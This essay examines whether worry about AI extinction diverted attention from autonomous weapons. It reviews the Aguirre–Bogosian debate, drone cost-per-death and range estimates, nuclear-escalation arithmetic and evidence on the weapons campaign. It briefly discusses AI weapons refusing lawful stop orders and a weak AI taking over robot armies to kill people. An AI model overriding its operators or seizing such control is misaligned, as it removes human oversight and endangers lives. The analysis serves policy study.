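Some people who fear an AI catastrophe have complained that others who share the fear take too little interest in autonomous weapons. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, did so in November 2020 in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*. He was addressing effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, many of whom put preventing human extinction first. He had the impression that parts of the movement thought autonomous weapons unimportant, though he had not seen anyone argue this in detail.

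Kyle Bogosian, who had served in a field artillery unit, told the movement's online forum in 2017 that its members should not spend any effort on a ban. Two years later, in *On AI weapons*, he went through the likely effects one by one and concluded, with a good deal of uncertainty, that the weapons were more likely to be a good development than a bad one. Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* describes a simpler view among people who work on AI safety, that drones cannot wipe out humanity and so distract from superintelligence. This reverses the displacement claim by treating killer robots as the distraction. The view may have become somewhat less common since. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the statement on extinction, covered the automation of warfare in the AI Safety Newsletter's *AI Layoffs and Automated Warfare*.

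Aguirre gave three reasons to care about autonomous weapons. First, an agreement on them would be a rehearsal and a precedent for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people can. Second, small drones that hunt people could become weapons of mass destruction. Third, autonomous weapons of many kinds could make wars, including nuclear wars, more likely to start and to escalate. He set aside software that only helps people identify targets, so his argument does not cover systems such as Lavender. He would ban only some autonomous weapons, starting with small anti-personnel drones, and would still allow the guns that defend ships against missiles.

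### A rehearsal for governing AGI

Aguirre's post lists seven parallels between autonomous weapons and AGI:

- Competitors tend to race, and the race is dangerous.
- Armies may get involved in AGI and are certain to be involved in weapons.
- National governments will probably have a hand in AGI and certainly have one in weapons.
- Developers are likely to work in secret, and some of what they learn may be dangerous to publish.
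- Both technologies raise serious questions of ethics and responsibility, which are perhaps plainer with weapons.
- People may be unable to predict or control what the systems do.
- Early systems are dangerous because they are incompetent, and later ones because they are competent.

The last, less obvious parallel is that the technology can be dangerous even when it works well. A crude drone may hit a bus it mistakes for a troop carrier, but an excellent drone will hit exactly the person its owner, who may be a dictator, wants dead.

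Control is also difficult because a weapon that always obeys would carry out an illegal attack, an order that human soldiers sometimes refuse. But a weapon that can refuse illegal orders might also refuse a lawful order to stop. Designers of AGI face much the same choice between a system that will help its users do wrong and one that may overrule them.

Bogosian thought the obedience of autonomous weapons mattered more than accidents or moral dilemmas, because it would decide who wins a struggle for power inside a country. Soldiers who broke with their governments helped the revolutions in Sudan and Armenia, and Bolivia's army and police made the president step down in 2019. A ruler with an obedient robot army would not have to worry about his forces turning against him. For now, Bogosian would support a rule that autonomous weapons must refuse to target their own country's people. That rule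 would be a red line on autonomous weapons, although he opposes campaigning against them.

He was less impressed by the parallel about responsibility. He wrote in his 2017 post that in the artillery an observer requests fire, a separate team checks the coordinates for civilians and friendly troops, and the gun crew shoots. No one person weighs the morality of the whole attack, and when it goes wrong the blame often falls on the commander whose procedures were bad. He expected the same to happen with machines. But a commander can ask the observer afterwards what he saw, which may not be possible with a system whose designers cannot fully explain its choices.

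Aguirre argues that when autonomous weapons fight each other, each side has a reason to make its own less predictable. Commanders want to know in advance what their weapons will do, but an enemy can learn and exploit behaviour that follows clear rules. Each side also has a reason to make its weapons faster than the other's, and eventually too fast for humans to intervene. Better AI would make both problems worse. One reader of the post replied that weapons designers could borrow a method from computer security, where engineers keep a program's behaviour fixed and well understood and randomise only a few values, such as secret keys. That might work for a drone's flight path, but a commander would be unlikely to accept randomness in the decision to open fire.

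The political part of the argument is that autonomous weapons are the easiest issue on which military powers can practise cooperation. The weapons were unpopular with researchers and the public, and few companies yet made money from them. In a survey commissioned by Stop Killer Robots, 61% of people opposed their use and 22% supported it. Bodies such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that has drawn up AI principles, leave military matters out so that their members can agree. They therefore gain no experience with the conflicts over national power that would matter most in a race to AGI.

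The longest reply to Aguirre came from a commenter who was apparently Bogosian, since he seemed to have written the two earlier sceptical posts. He doubted that anyone had learned much about governing AGI from the treaty against landmines, and he expected agreement on AI weapons to get harder as the weapons became more useful in battle. Aguirre thought the ban on biological weapons was a better comparison, and said that agreements on easier subjects would prove little because armies would have nothing at stake. But Bogosian's prediction has held up well. Several of Russia's neighbours abstained in a UN vote on autonomous weapons in 2024, after the war in Ukraine had shown what drones could do, and thirteen years of talks in Geneva have not produced a treaty. Agreement on these weapons was probably never going to be as easy as Aguirre hoped.

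Aguirre had written that an agreement would set a precedent by showing each country that some cooperation serves its own interests. Another commenter pointed out that countries in an arms race often know this already. All of them would be better off if everyone held back, but each also gains by building while the others hold back, and they have no way to verify that the others are doing so. Aguirre accepted that he had put the point unclearly. So a weapons treaty would best prepare the way for limits on advanced AI if it gave diplomats and engineers practice in checking compliance.

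The case also depends on who builds AGI. One reader thought there was at least a 30% chance that the first very capable system would come from work on science or profitable services, and saw no reason why a treaty about warfare would be the right tool for that. Aguirre agreed that work on weapons would be less relevant if private companies led and armies played a minor part, but he wanted to prepare for several possibilities. Companies have led since then, which weakens the case for weapons as a precedent. However, the Pentagon's use of commercial models in the Iran war suggests that the part armies play won't stay minor for long.

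### What the campaign might cost

The critics who also worried about advanced AI doubted that a treaty would help, and some thought campaigning for one could do harm.

Bogosian argued that a ban would deprive engineers of a chance to learn from autonomous weapons how to make other AI safe. He reasoned that military equipment is generally sturdier than civilian equipment, and that ethics panels and foreign observers would watch a machine that kills people very closely. In his later reply, he added that the aim should be to prepare for the responsible development of AGI, not for a ban on it. Aguirre answered that hardly anyone wanted to ban all autonomous weapons, so armies could still gain experience with defensive and non-lethal ones.

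Armies do not seem to have used this opportunity well so far. According to AI Now Institute's *Safety and War*, there is no evidence that military AI meets even basic principles of safety engineering. Opinion about AGI has also shifted. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked governments to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe. A ban on some weapons is a closer precedent for that demand than for the "responsible development" that Bogosian had in mind. People who would rather regulate AGI than ban it might learn more from the other half of the proposed weapons treaty, which would set rules on testing, supervision and shutdown.

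A reader expected a weapons treaty to make little difference to either armies or AGI, and feared that it would use up the willingness of governments and companies to accept any global rules. Aguirre saw no reason to think that this willingness was fixed. He expected one agreement to make the next easier, though he allowed that treaties might work like domestic politics, where a leader has limited political capital. If he had to choose, he would take a sensible treaty on powerful AI over one on weapons.

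The reader's more specific worry was that if regulators imposed a costly and pointless rule on military AI, companies would expect more of the same and resist later rules that mattered. This is a better argument than the general one about goodwill, because it depends on the quality of the rule. It gives campaigners a reason to choose their demands carefully, but not to give up campaigning.

Some critics were afraid of annoying the American military. Aguirre had heard that people who campaigned against autonomous weapons would lose influence in Washington on other subjects, and he thought this badly mistaken. He believed that limits on the weapons would make the United States safer, and that officials failed to see this because they heard too little from people who understood AI. He added that the government and the armed forces contain many people with different interests.

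Bogosian made a harsher version of the argument, that public campaigns work mainly in liberal democracies and so discourage engineers there but not in Russia or China. Those two governments then have less reason to negotiate, because they can see their rivals holding themselves back. One of his examples was Google, which left Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage with AI, after protests by its employees. But other companies took over the work, and American commanders relied on Maven in Iran in 2026. The protest therefore seems to have had less effect than Bogosian feared or the employees hoped.

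Aguirre answered that people have to regard a weapon as unacceptable before governments will agree to give it up. Bogosian replied that a country may need to be willing to build a weapon in order to persuade others not to. He thought some weapons are bad enough to justify a treaty but not bad enough for one side to renounce alone. Both men preferred an agreement that binds everyone, and they mainly disagreed about whether public fear of killer robots helps bring one about.

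The most sweeping objection came from a reader who believed that most regulation does more harm than good. He argued that laws and treaties suit complicated technology badly because they have to be simple and survive people who look for loopholes. He thought that the Future of Life Institute assumed a good law existed, and that the institute would lose the trust it needed for work on AGI if the law was bad. Aguirre replied that armies will have some policy on autonomous weapons whatever campaigners do, so having no policy is not an option. He compared a weapons treaty with the bans on biological weapons and on nuclear weapons in space, which he thought had made the world safer at little cost to industry.

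Both examples have more problems than he suggested. The reader objected that the space treaty had left companies unsure whether they could own anything they mined on the moon. The Soviet Union joined the ban on biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge programme to make them, and the treaty had no inspectors to discover it. Even so, both treaties probably did far more good than harm, and a general suspicion of regulation is a poor guide to whether a particular weapon should be legal.

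The suspicion was more useful on details. Another reader wrote in 2020 that requiring a "human in the loop" might achieve very little, because an official could sit in an office and press "confirm" every time without understanding which factors the machine had used. The Israeli officer B. later described his 20-second reviews in much the same way. The same reader thought campaigners should have written a workable proposal before they began. They now have one in the Geneva draft, which sets limits on time, area and types of target.

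### Small drones as weapons of mass destruction

Aguirre defines a weapon of mass destruction by how few people it takes to use it. Guns and tanks need many soldiers to kill many people, but with a nuclear bomb, one person's decision can kill a city's population without an army. Drones that find and kill people by themselves would also meet this definition. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute showed such drones in a short fictional film, *Slaughterbots*, which gave them their popular name.

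In Aguirre's estimate, a $100 drone that succeeds half the time costs $200 per death. He doubled this to $400 to pay for delivery, so 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million and require 200,000 drones. He thought the drones might fit into one large shipping container, which leaves about a third of a litre for each.

Such drones would also be more tempting to use than a nuclear bomb. They would leave buildings standing, so an invader could move in afterwards. They could spare children, or pick out people of one ethnic group. An attacker who thinks he is killing only the guilty may have fewer scruples.

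For a country that already has nuclear weapons, they cost less per death than drones. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) lists prices of about $4.9 million for an American B61 bomb and $48.5 million for a Minuteman III missile with three warheads. Aguirre cites an estimate that a 100-kiloton explosion over the centre of San Francisco would kill 200,000 people. A B61 that killed that many would cost about $25 per death, not counting the aircraft. Drones would save money mainly for a government that has no nuclear weapons and either cannot spend billions on developing them or cannot obtain the uranium or plutonium.

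The war in Ukraine suggests that Aguirre's guess of $400, made before the war, was fairly close. According to *What happens when war gets automated?* (2026), from Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropists, Ukrainian drones can kill a Russian soldier for around $1,000. But human pilots choose the targets for most of these drones, so killing 100,000 people with them would still take an army. The war has not shown that a handful of people could use small drones to kill a city's population, which is what would make them weapons of mass destruction. Founders Pledge mentions early reports of a Ukrainian drone that locks onto soldiers' faces and then fires, and a weapon like that would come closer to making this possible.

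In his reply, Bogosian argued that the drones' short range and the city's defences would limit any attack. By his figures, a $100 drone flies only about 100 metres from its controller, and consumer models with a range of several kilometres cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. At 20 kilometres an hour, a swarm released from one container would need half an hour to spread ten kilometres. By then people would have heard the explosions, read the warnings on their phones and gone indoors, and the batteries would soon run out. Cities could also keep their own drones to shoot down attackers.

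Aguirre called this speculative. He said it assumed that attackers would improve little and that defenders would be able and willing to protect every soft target. Even if it were right, he added, people would have to live with the expense and the fear. Bogosian answered that if attack improves, so will defence. He also noted that nobody seemed to be developing slaughterbots three years after the film. Aguirre replied by pointing to the Turkish Kargu drone.

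Experience since then supports each of them in part. Small attack drones in Ukraine fly several kilometres and have killed very large numbers of soldiers, so the range problem was easier to solve than Bogosian thought. But jamming stops many of them, and soldiers learn to take cover. Neither fact is strong evidence about how a surprise attack on an undefended city would go. Founders Pledge reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus give a 75% chance that slaughterbots will kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035. That threshold is less than a thousandth of the death toll in Aguirre's example.

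Maas and colleagues set the threshold for a global catastrophe at a million deaths within a few years across several regions of the world. Killing that many people would take two million drones, which would cost $400 million at Aguirre's prices. Many governments could afford that, but people bought only about five million consumer drones worldwide in 2020. Maas and colleagues concluded that swarms were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near future, because production is limited and because states that want to kill on that scale already have better means. The limit on production now looks weaker, because they relied partly on a 2019 forecast that armies would buy about 2,000 attack drones in ten years, and the war in Ukraine has made that forecast obsolete. Their point about better means still holds for the nuclear powers. Maas and colleagues left open some worse cases, such as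 swarms that carry chemical or biological weapons, or a government that uses swarms for genocide at home.

Turchin, writing in about 2018, asked what it would take for drones to kill everybody. One $30 drone for each of ten billion people would cost $300 billion for the drones alone. He turned the usual objections into conditions. Each drone would have to cost less than $10, perhaps less than $1, and have a range of more than 1,000 kilometres, possibly by riding on a larger drone. Swarms would have to get through defences or outlast them. Some power would have to build tens of billions of drones and then turn them on civilians or lose control of them, which he thought conceivable only amid arms races and intense global conflict. Superintelligence would have to arrive at least several years after cheap, capable AI for drones, since otherwise it would be the greater danger.

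He put the chance of all this at about 1%, which was a rough impression rather than a calculation. At least two of his conditions look less likely now. General AI has advanced very quickly, so the long delay he required seems implausible. His price estimate also relied on a forecast that people would buy 67 million consumer drones in 2021, but actual sales in 2020 were about a tenth of what that forecast implied. He thought drones were much more likely to add to the destruction in a world war also fought with nuclear and biological weapons.

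Turchin also answered people who see drones as a distraction. He argued that an AI system would normally have to be extremely intelligent to kill everyone, because it would have to invent the means. If huge robot armies already existed, a quite unintelligent system could do it by taking control of them and instructing them to find and kill people. Bogosian replied to similar worries that a superintelligent system would have plenty of other methods, such as biotechnology. He is probably right about superintelligence, but Turchin's argument is about weaker systems, which may exist first. If Turchin is right, limiting the size of robot armies would also be a precaution against loss of control.

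### Escalation

Aguirre expected autonomous weapons to cause wars in several ways. They would make assassination easier and harder to trace. Governments would attack more readily if they had no pilots or soldiers to lose. Countries that had spent decades building up their armed forces might suddenly become weaker than a neighbour with better software. Worst of all, during a crisis that two governments wanted to settle, their machines might start shooting at each other too fast for anyone to stop them.

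Aguirre used algebra to compare the lives at stake. Suppose a conventional war would kill N soldiers and has a probability p of turning into a nuclear war that kills M people. Replacing the soldiers with machines saves the N soldiers but may raise the probability to q. On average, more people die with machines whenever (q − p) × M is greater than N. Aguirre assumed that N would be tens of thousands at most. With N at 50,000 and M at one billion, machines cause more deaths than they prevent if they raise the probability of nuclear war by more than 1 in 20,000.

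He then did the sum for the whole world. Estimates of the chance of a nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades ran from about 0.5% to 20%, and such a war might kill between one and seven billion people. Aguirre supposed that autonomous weapons would raise the chance by a tenth of its value, for instance from 10% to 11%. At the low end this adds 0.05 percentage points, which multiplied by one billion gives 500,000 expected deaths. At the high end it adds two percentage points, which multiplied by seven billion gives 140 million. (The post prints 150 million.)

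Bogosian also estimated how many lives automation could save. About 87,000 people a year were dying in wars that involved states, and if automation cut this by a quarter, it would save around 650,000 lives in thirty years. The middle column of the table uses his midpoints of 10% and four billion, and the last row shows how large an increase in the nuclear risk would cancel out the lives saved.

| | Low | Middle | High |
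|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear war | 0.5% | 10% | 20% |
| Deaths in that war | 1 billion | 4 billion | 7 billion |
| Expected deaths if the chance rises by a tenth | 500,000 | 40 million | 140 million |
| Rise that would cancel 650,000 lives saved | 13% | 0.16% | 0.05% |

At the low end, autonomous weapons would have a slight net benefit, with 650,000 lives saved and 500,000 lost. Everywhere else, even a tiny increase in the risk of nuclear war outweighs the benefit. Bogosian accepted this during the exchange and wrote that escalation to nuclear war now seemed to him much more important than some of the direct effects.

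The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the weapons raise the risk of nuclear war at all. Aguirre chose the 10% as an illustration and did not derive it. The size of M matters less, although another commenter rightly pointed out that experts disagree about nuclear winter, the cooling from smoke that could ruin harvests around the world. Without nuclear winter, a nuclear war would be unlikely to kill seven billion people.

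Bogosian argued that the increase in the risk of escalation might be small. If two patrols of robots destroy each other, there are no dead soldiers to avenge, and one government can pay the other for its lost machines. He compared such incidents with a "flash crash", in which trading programs send share prices tumbling for a few minutes without causing a recession. An enemy might also hesitate to launch a surprise attack on machines that react instantly. He still expected escalation to become somewhat more of a problem overall.

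He also doubted that making soldiers safer would lead to many more wars. If half the people who die in wars are civilians, and machines replace every soldier, the number of wars would have to more than double before total deaths rose. If three-quarters are civilians, it would have to rise by more than a third. He thought both increases unlikely, because a government would still fear for its own civilians. This is a fair reply to the worry about ordinary wars, but it leaves out nuclear war, which accounts for most of the total in Aguirre's calculation.

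In his reply to Aguirre, Bogosian also asked how the weapons could be dangerously prone to escalation and yet seem risk-free to the governments that use them. Both can be true if governments misjudge the risk. A leader may send drones across a border because no pilot can die, and learn only later how the other side's machines respond.

The wars since 2020 do not settle the matter. The war in Ukraine has involved a nuclear power and years of heavy drone use without turning nuclear, but people controlled most of the drones, and Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. Aguirre worried about two nuclear powers facing each other with large forces of autonomous weapons, which has not happened yet. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) still lists unanticipated escalation and poor reliability in unfamiliar settings among the new risks of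 AI weapons, and the two could easily combine.

### AI and nuclear weapons

Maas and colleagues agree with Aguirre that nuclear war is the main danger, but they see different causes. They think military AI has a much higher potential for catastrophe where it involves nuclear weapons than in swarms of drones, and they describe six ways in which AI in, around or against nuclear forces could make escalation more likely. For example, early-warning software might mistake a harmless rocket for an attack. If a government believed a rival could use AI to find its hidden missiles, it might feel pressure to fire them before losing them.

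If they are right, a treaty on autonomous weapons would miss much of the problem. The Geneva draft would not cover the early-warning software or the software that searches for missiles, because neither selects and attacks a target. The Global Call's red line on nuclear command comes closer, since it would keep critical command decisions away from AI, but it might not cover software that only informs those decisions. Someone whose main concern is nuclear war might therefore reasonably put another agreement first. This doesn't refute Aguirre, who also worried about machines that start a conventional war which then turns nuclear.

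Ruhl (2022) drew a similar conclusion for philanthropists in *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*. He agreed that people who care about humanity's long-term survival should take military AI seriously, mostly because it could affect the chance of nuclear war or war between great powers. But he advised donors to work with the most important governments instead of large multilateral forums, and to fund research and confidence-building measures (modest steps such as sharing information so that rivals do not misread each other).

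Founders Pledge, which published Ruhl's research, paid for talks between American and Chinese experts. Presidents Biden and Xi later declared publicly that humans should stay in control of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and a similar position entered American law a few weeks afterwards. Founders Pledge credits the declaration to years of such work, though it gives no evidence of how much the talks contributed. The two governments reached this understanding without waiting for a consensus of 128 states. However, the declaration is not a treaty and has no inspectors, and it covers the launch decision but not software that might lead a president to launch.

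## Whether attention to catastrophe took attention from autonomous weapons

The displacement claim could mean that the public worries less about present harms, that funders give less money to work on them, or that governments spend less time on them. Only the first has been tested directly by experiment. The evidence on funders and governments is more indirect, and much of it comes from the weapons campaign's own annual reports and from the dates on which governments decided to exempt the military from their AI laws.

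### Public concern

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, reported three online experiments with 10,800 people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice.

Some participants read five headlines and article openings about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's current harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines, all in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

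Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm is within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, a few will look significant by chance, so they corrected for this. An asterisk marks effects that stayed significant after the correction.

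| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
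| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines slightly raised or barely changed most ratings of immediate harm, which should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read, though they expected both to have about the same impact.

The exception is the −0.42 from May, which is the largest effect in the table and only just missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051, against the usual cutoff of 0.05). It did not reappear in June's larger sample. Averaging the two results gives a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, which is small but may not be zero. The May experiment was the only one with British participants, so the effect may differ between countries.

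The test does not seem to have included weapons. The article lists biased decisions, misinformation, deepfake pornography and job losses as immediate harms, and its main text does not mention autonomous weapons or military AI. The result therefore applies to weapons only if people think about them in roughly the same way as those harms. They may not, because a story about AI escaping human control could easily remind a reader of killer robots, which films have mixed up with rogue AI for decades, and might then make the reader more worried about weapons.

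The experiments also measured the effect of reading five headlines in one sitting, which is very different from years of news coverage. And ratings let people express high concern about every risk at once, whereas critics say that attention is scarce. Rankings would test that claim better, because moving one risk up moves another down. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for some rankings in the first two experiments, but the published article concentrates on the ratings.

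In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned polls on autonomous weapons in 2018 and in December 2020, the later one in 28 countries, according to its *Annual Report 2020* (2022). Asking the same questions again would be a more direct test for weapons, since it would show whether opposition has fallen since the extinction letters, but not why.

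Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for his scepticism about claims made for AI, wrote when the study came out that he had been wrong about distraction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post about the study, quotes him as saying that he had given up the argument more than a year earlier, so the experiments weren't what persuaded him. A reader of the post sensibly cautioned that the result may hold for people with a passing interest in AI, but that people firmly in one camp often dismiss the other camp's concerns, and committed people are the ones who run campaigns and decide on grants.

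### Searches and news coverage

In late 2023, about half a year after the statement on extinction, an AI governance researcher looked more broadly at whether concern about extinction had reduced attention to present harms. The researcher, who disclosed being closer to the people who worry about extinction than to their critics, examined new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants, and the parallel with climate change and older environmental problems. The researcher concluded that it probably had not by then, although each kind of evidence was weak by itself.

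The search data are the most useful evidence here because "lethal autonomous weapons" was one of the fourteen topics. The researcher used a simple statistical model to separate the effect of interest in extinction from the effect of interest in AI generally. The estimated effect of interest in extinction on interest in autonomous weapons was slightly positive, at 0.1 standard deviations, but the plausible range ran from −0.16 to 0.30, so there may well have been no effect. The estimate was 0.3 for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group founded by Joy Buolamwini, and −0.3 for copyright.

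The raw figures look worse for the weapons campaign. Searches for autonomous weapons were half a standard deviation lower after the burst of extinction news in the spring of 2023 than in the months between ChatGPT's release and that burst. Searches rose for eleven of the fourteen topics and fell most for autonomous weapons. The researcher still wrote that interest in autonomous weapons had been increasing since the spring. Both can be true if interest dropped in the spring and then only partly recovered.

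The fall is the best evidence in these data for displacement, but it has another likely explanation. In February 2023 the Netherlands held the first international summit on military AI, Costa Rica held a regional conference on autonomous weapons, and the United States published its declaration on military AI. A month with so much news would make the following months look quiet. The model isn't reliable enough to show which explanation is right. It also implied that interest in extinction reduced searches for Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher on AI safety, which is hard to believe.

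Critics of the extinction campaigns kept their audience in 2023, and several gained Twitter followers faster during and after the news about extinction risk than before it. The jump was especially clear for Narayanan, Meredith Whittaker and the linguist Emily Bender. This fits the idea that a public argument brings attention to both sides, although none of the three is known mainly for work on weapons.

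Later studies suggest that extinction never received much news coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined coverage in 27 countries and found that journalists wrote most about risks to society, such as economic and political ones, followed by legal and rights-related risks. Existential risks came fifth of six categories, ahead of environmental ones. So little coverage cannot have displaced much else, unless it took most of its space from one other subject that also received little.

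Autonomous weapons could be such a neighbour. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares news coverage with the MIT Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks drawn largely from academic papers. Malicious actors and misuse was the second most common category in the news and the third in the papers. The repository includes weapons in this category along with cyberattacks and fraud, so the category's high rank in the news may be due mostly to stories about scams.

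Campaigners themselves have complained that extinction is a poor way to hold the public's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) concluded that messages centred on it had not produced sustained mobilisation. They blame people's reluctance to think about death, their difficulty in imagining exponential growth, and the lack of connection with their own lives. Reluctance to think about death and the lack of personal connection probably hinder the weapons campaign too, at least in countries at peace.

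### The weapons campaign before and after 2023

If the extinction letters had drawn people and governments away from autonomous weapons, the campaign to ban those weapons should have slowed after the spring of 2023. The campaign's annual reports cover April to March, so the year that ended in March 2023 is a convenient baseline. The pause letter came out nine days before that year ended.

| Year ending | Member organisations | States calling for a treaty | Small grants to members |
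|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 183 | 70 | $417,000 |
| March 2023 | 232 | 90 | $309,200 |
| March 2024 | 253 | 117 | $224,900 |
| March 2025 | 274 | over 120 | $232,280 |

The number of states calling for a treaty rose fastest in the first year after the letters, by 27, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2023* (2024). Campaigners lobbied the representatives of 171 states before the General Assembly's first vote on autonomous weapons that year. The coalition's membership growth slowed to 9%, from 27% the year before, but was still faster than the 5% in the year to March 2022. By the end of 2025 the coalition had 301 members in 76 countries.

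Much of this progress was already under way before the extinction letters, so it would be wrong to credit the letters with it. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2022* (2024) describes the 70-state statement in New York, the Latin American and Caribbean appeal for a treaty, and a resolution on new military technologies that the Human Rights Council adopted unanimously in October 2022. The war in Ukraine and the release of ChatGPT probably also made diplomats more interested in military AI.

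Support grew much more slowly after March 2024. Attention to catastrophe may have had a delayed effect, but there are also more ordinary explanations. With 117 states in favour, most of the governments that were easy to persuade had already declared their support, and the remaining governments included the main military powers and many of their allies. The campaign also lost its coordinator and its government relations manager in January 2024, and its new executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, did not start until January 2025.

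The campaign's own wider agenda did compete for its time. In 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025*, it expanded its work from autonomous weapons alone to AI-enabled targeting and decision-support systems. Van Rooijen wrote that the treaty was still the main objective, and described the weapons as the end of a "pipeline of harm" that begins when somebody collects personal data without consent. The campaign had taken on more of the present harms that critics accuse others of neglecting, and any effort this diverted from the treaty went to work on software like Lavender, not on superintelligence.

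The campaign had sometimes used the language of catastrophe itself. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2021* (2024), which covers the year to March 2022, called autonomous weapons an "urgent and existential threat to humanity". The case against killer robots thus included talk of existential threats a year before the Center for AI Safety wrote its sentence about extinction.

None of this shows how fast the campaign would have grown if nobody had warned of extinction. Perhaps it would have had the support of 140 states by March 2024. But critics who say that autonomous weapons lost attention would need to explain why the year with the most talk of extinction was also the campaign's best year with governments.

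### Money

The campaign's small grants to its members fell by 46% in two years. More than half of that fall came in the year to March 2023, before the letters could have had any effect. The rest came the following year, and the grants then recovered slightly. The grants are only part of the budget, so they may have fallen because the campaign chose to spend more on staff or delegations.

Its total income is harder to follow. In the year to March 2021 it received about 1.16 million (probably US dollars, though the accounts do not give the currency), down from 1.38 million the year before. In August 2025 it began to operate as an independent Swiss association, and by the end of December it had received about 1.2 million francs and spent about 480,000. At that rate it would spend about 1.16 million francs in a year, compared with total spending of 1.12 million in 2020–21. The income should not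 be scaled up in the same way, because it may include reserves from the association's former host or grants for the year ahead.

Those figures do not suggest a collapse, although they leave out the years when displacement would have been most likely. They also show that the campaign is vulnerable, because most of its money has come through a single channel, the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation in Geneva. In 2020–21 the donors behind that money were an anonymous private group. Outsiders would have no way of knowing if a few of them had switched from funding work on weapons to funding AI safety. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2024* (2025) made finding other donors and multi-year funding the priority for 2025.

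Funders stayed interested in AI's other present harms in 2023. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 for five years in 2021 and $1.33 million for three years in August 2023. The annual amount rose from about $114,000 to about $443,000, although the group's founder, Buolamwini, had warned that talk of extinction would divert resources. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so some of these decisions may reflect funders' views before the letters. Little of the money was for work on weapons.

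AI safety receives far more money than the campaign to ban autonomous weapons. *Here’s the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up*, a post written for effective altruists, puts AI safety among several causes that receive hundreds of millions of dollars from philanthropists. Even a small part of that would be many times the weapons campaign's budget. But this gap is not evidence that AI safety took money from the weapons campaign, since the donors who pay for AI safety might otherwise have given to malaria nets or kept the money.

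According to the same post, philanthropic funding for nuclear security had shrunk from $50 million to $30 million a year. The MacArthur Foundation, long the field's largest private funder, had announced in 2021 that it was leaving. Funding for disarmament can therefore fall for reasons unrelated to rogue AI.

Before the letters, some people concerned about catastrophe made the opposite complaint. Ruhl wrote in 2022 that killer robots received much more media attention and funding than the strategic risks of military AI, such as an accidental nuclear war. The present evidence does not prove that concern about extinction took money from the weapons campaign, and the timing of the cuts in small grants counts somewhat against that claim.

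### Why AI laws and summits leave out war

Most of the new rules on AI do not apply to armies, as the critics say, but governments had mostly decided this before the extinction campaigns began. The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 excluded systems made or used exclusively for military purposes. In December 2022 the member states agreed on a version that also excluded national security. The final Act, in force since August 2024, keeps both exclusions.

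The member states had a clear interest in the military exclusion, because the EU's treaties leave national security to them and few governments want Brussels to inspect their weapons. The exclusion was already more than two years old when Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in a major speech in September 2023.

The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 members, has an even older reason, since its founding statute of 1949 puts national defence outside its remit. Its AI convention, opened for signature in September 2024, repeats the exclusion and also lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security. Negotiators agreed on that exemption while the risk of human extinction from AI was in the news, which could have distracted them. More likely, their governments did not want a treaty to restrict their intelligence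 services.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set reporting rules for the largest models and also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". It left most military and intelligence uses to a separate memorandum, which the White House issued a year later. Narayanan cites the order as an early example of the AI safety and AI ethics camps benefiting from each other's efforts, even though they were generally unwilling to work together. This is evidence that attention to future civilian harms did not take attention from present ones, but it is not much evidence about war.

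The Bletchley summit is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four discussions of risk were on topics related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The British organisers had written that they did not mean to play down the wider harms, which they thought national governments and existing international processes could handle. Even the researcher who found little sign of distraction elsewhere counted the summit as some evidence of it.

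Other processes did exist for weapons, though. The Dutch summit on military AI, held a month before the pause letter, had started a separate series of summits. The first resolution on autonomous weapons passed its committee vote in New York on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened. A committee of the British House of Lords was finishing an inquiry into AI in weapon systems and published its report a month later. The ministers' discussion of rogue AI at Bletchley therefore did not take up the only time their governments had for autonomous weapons.

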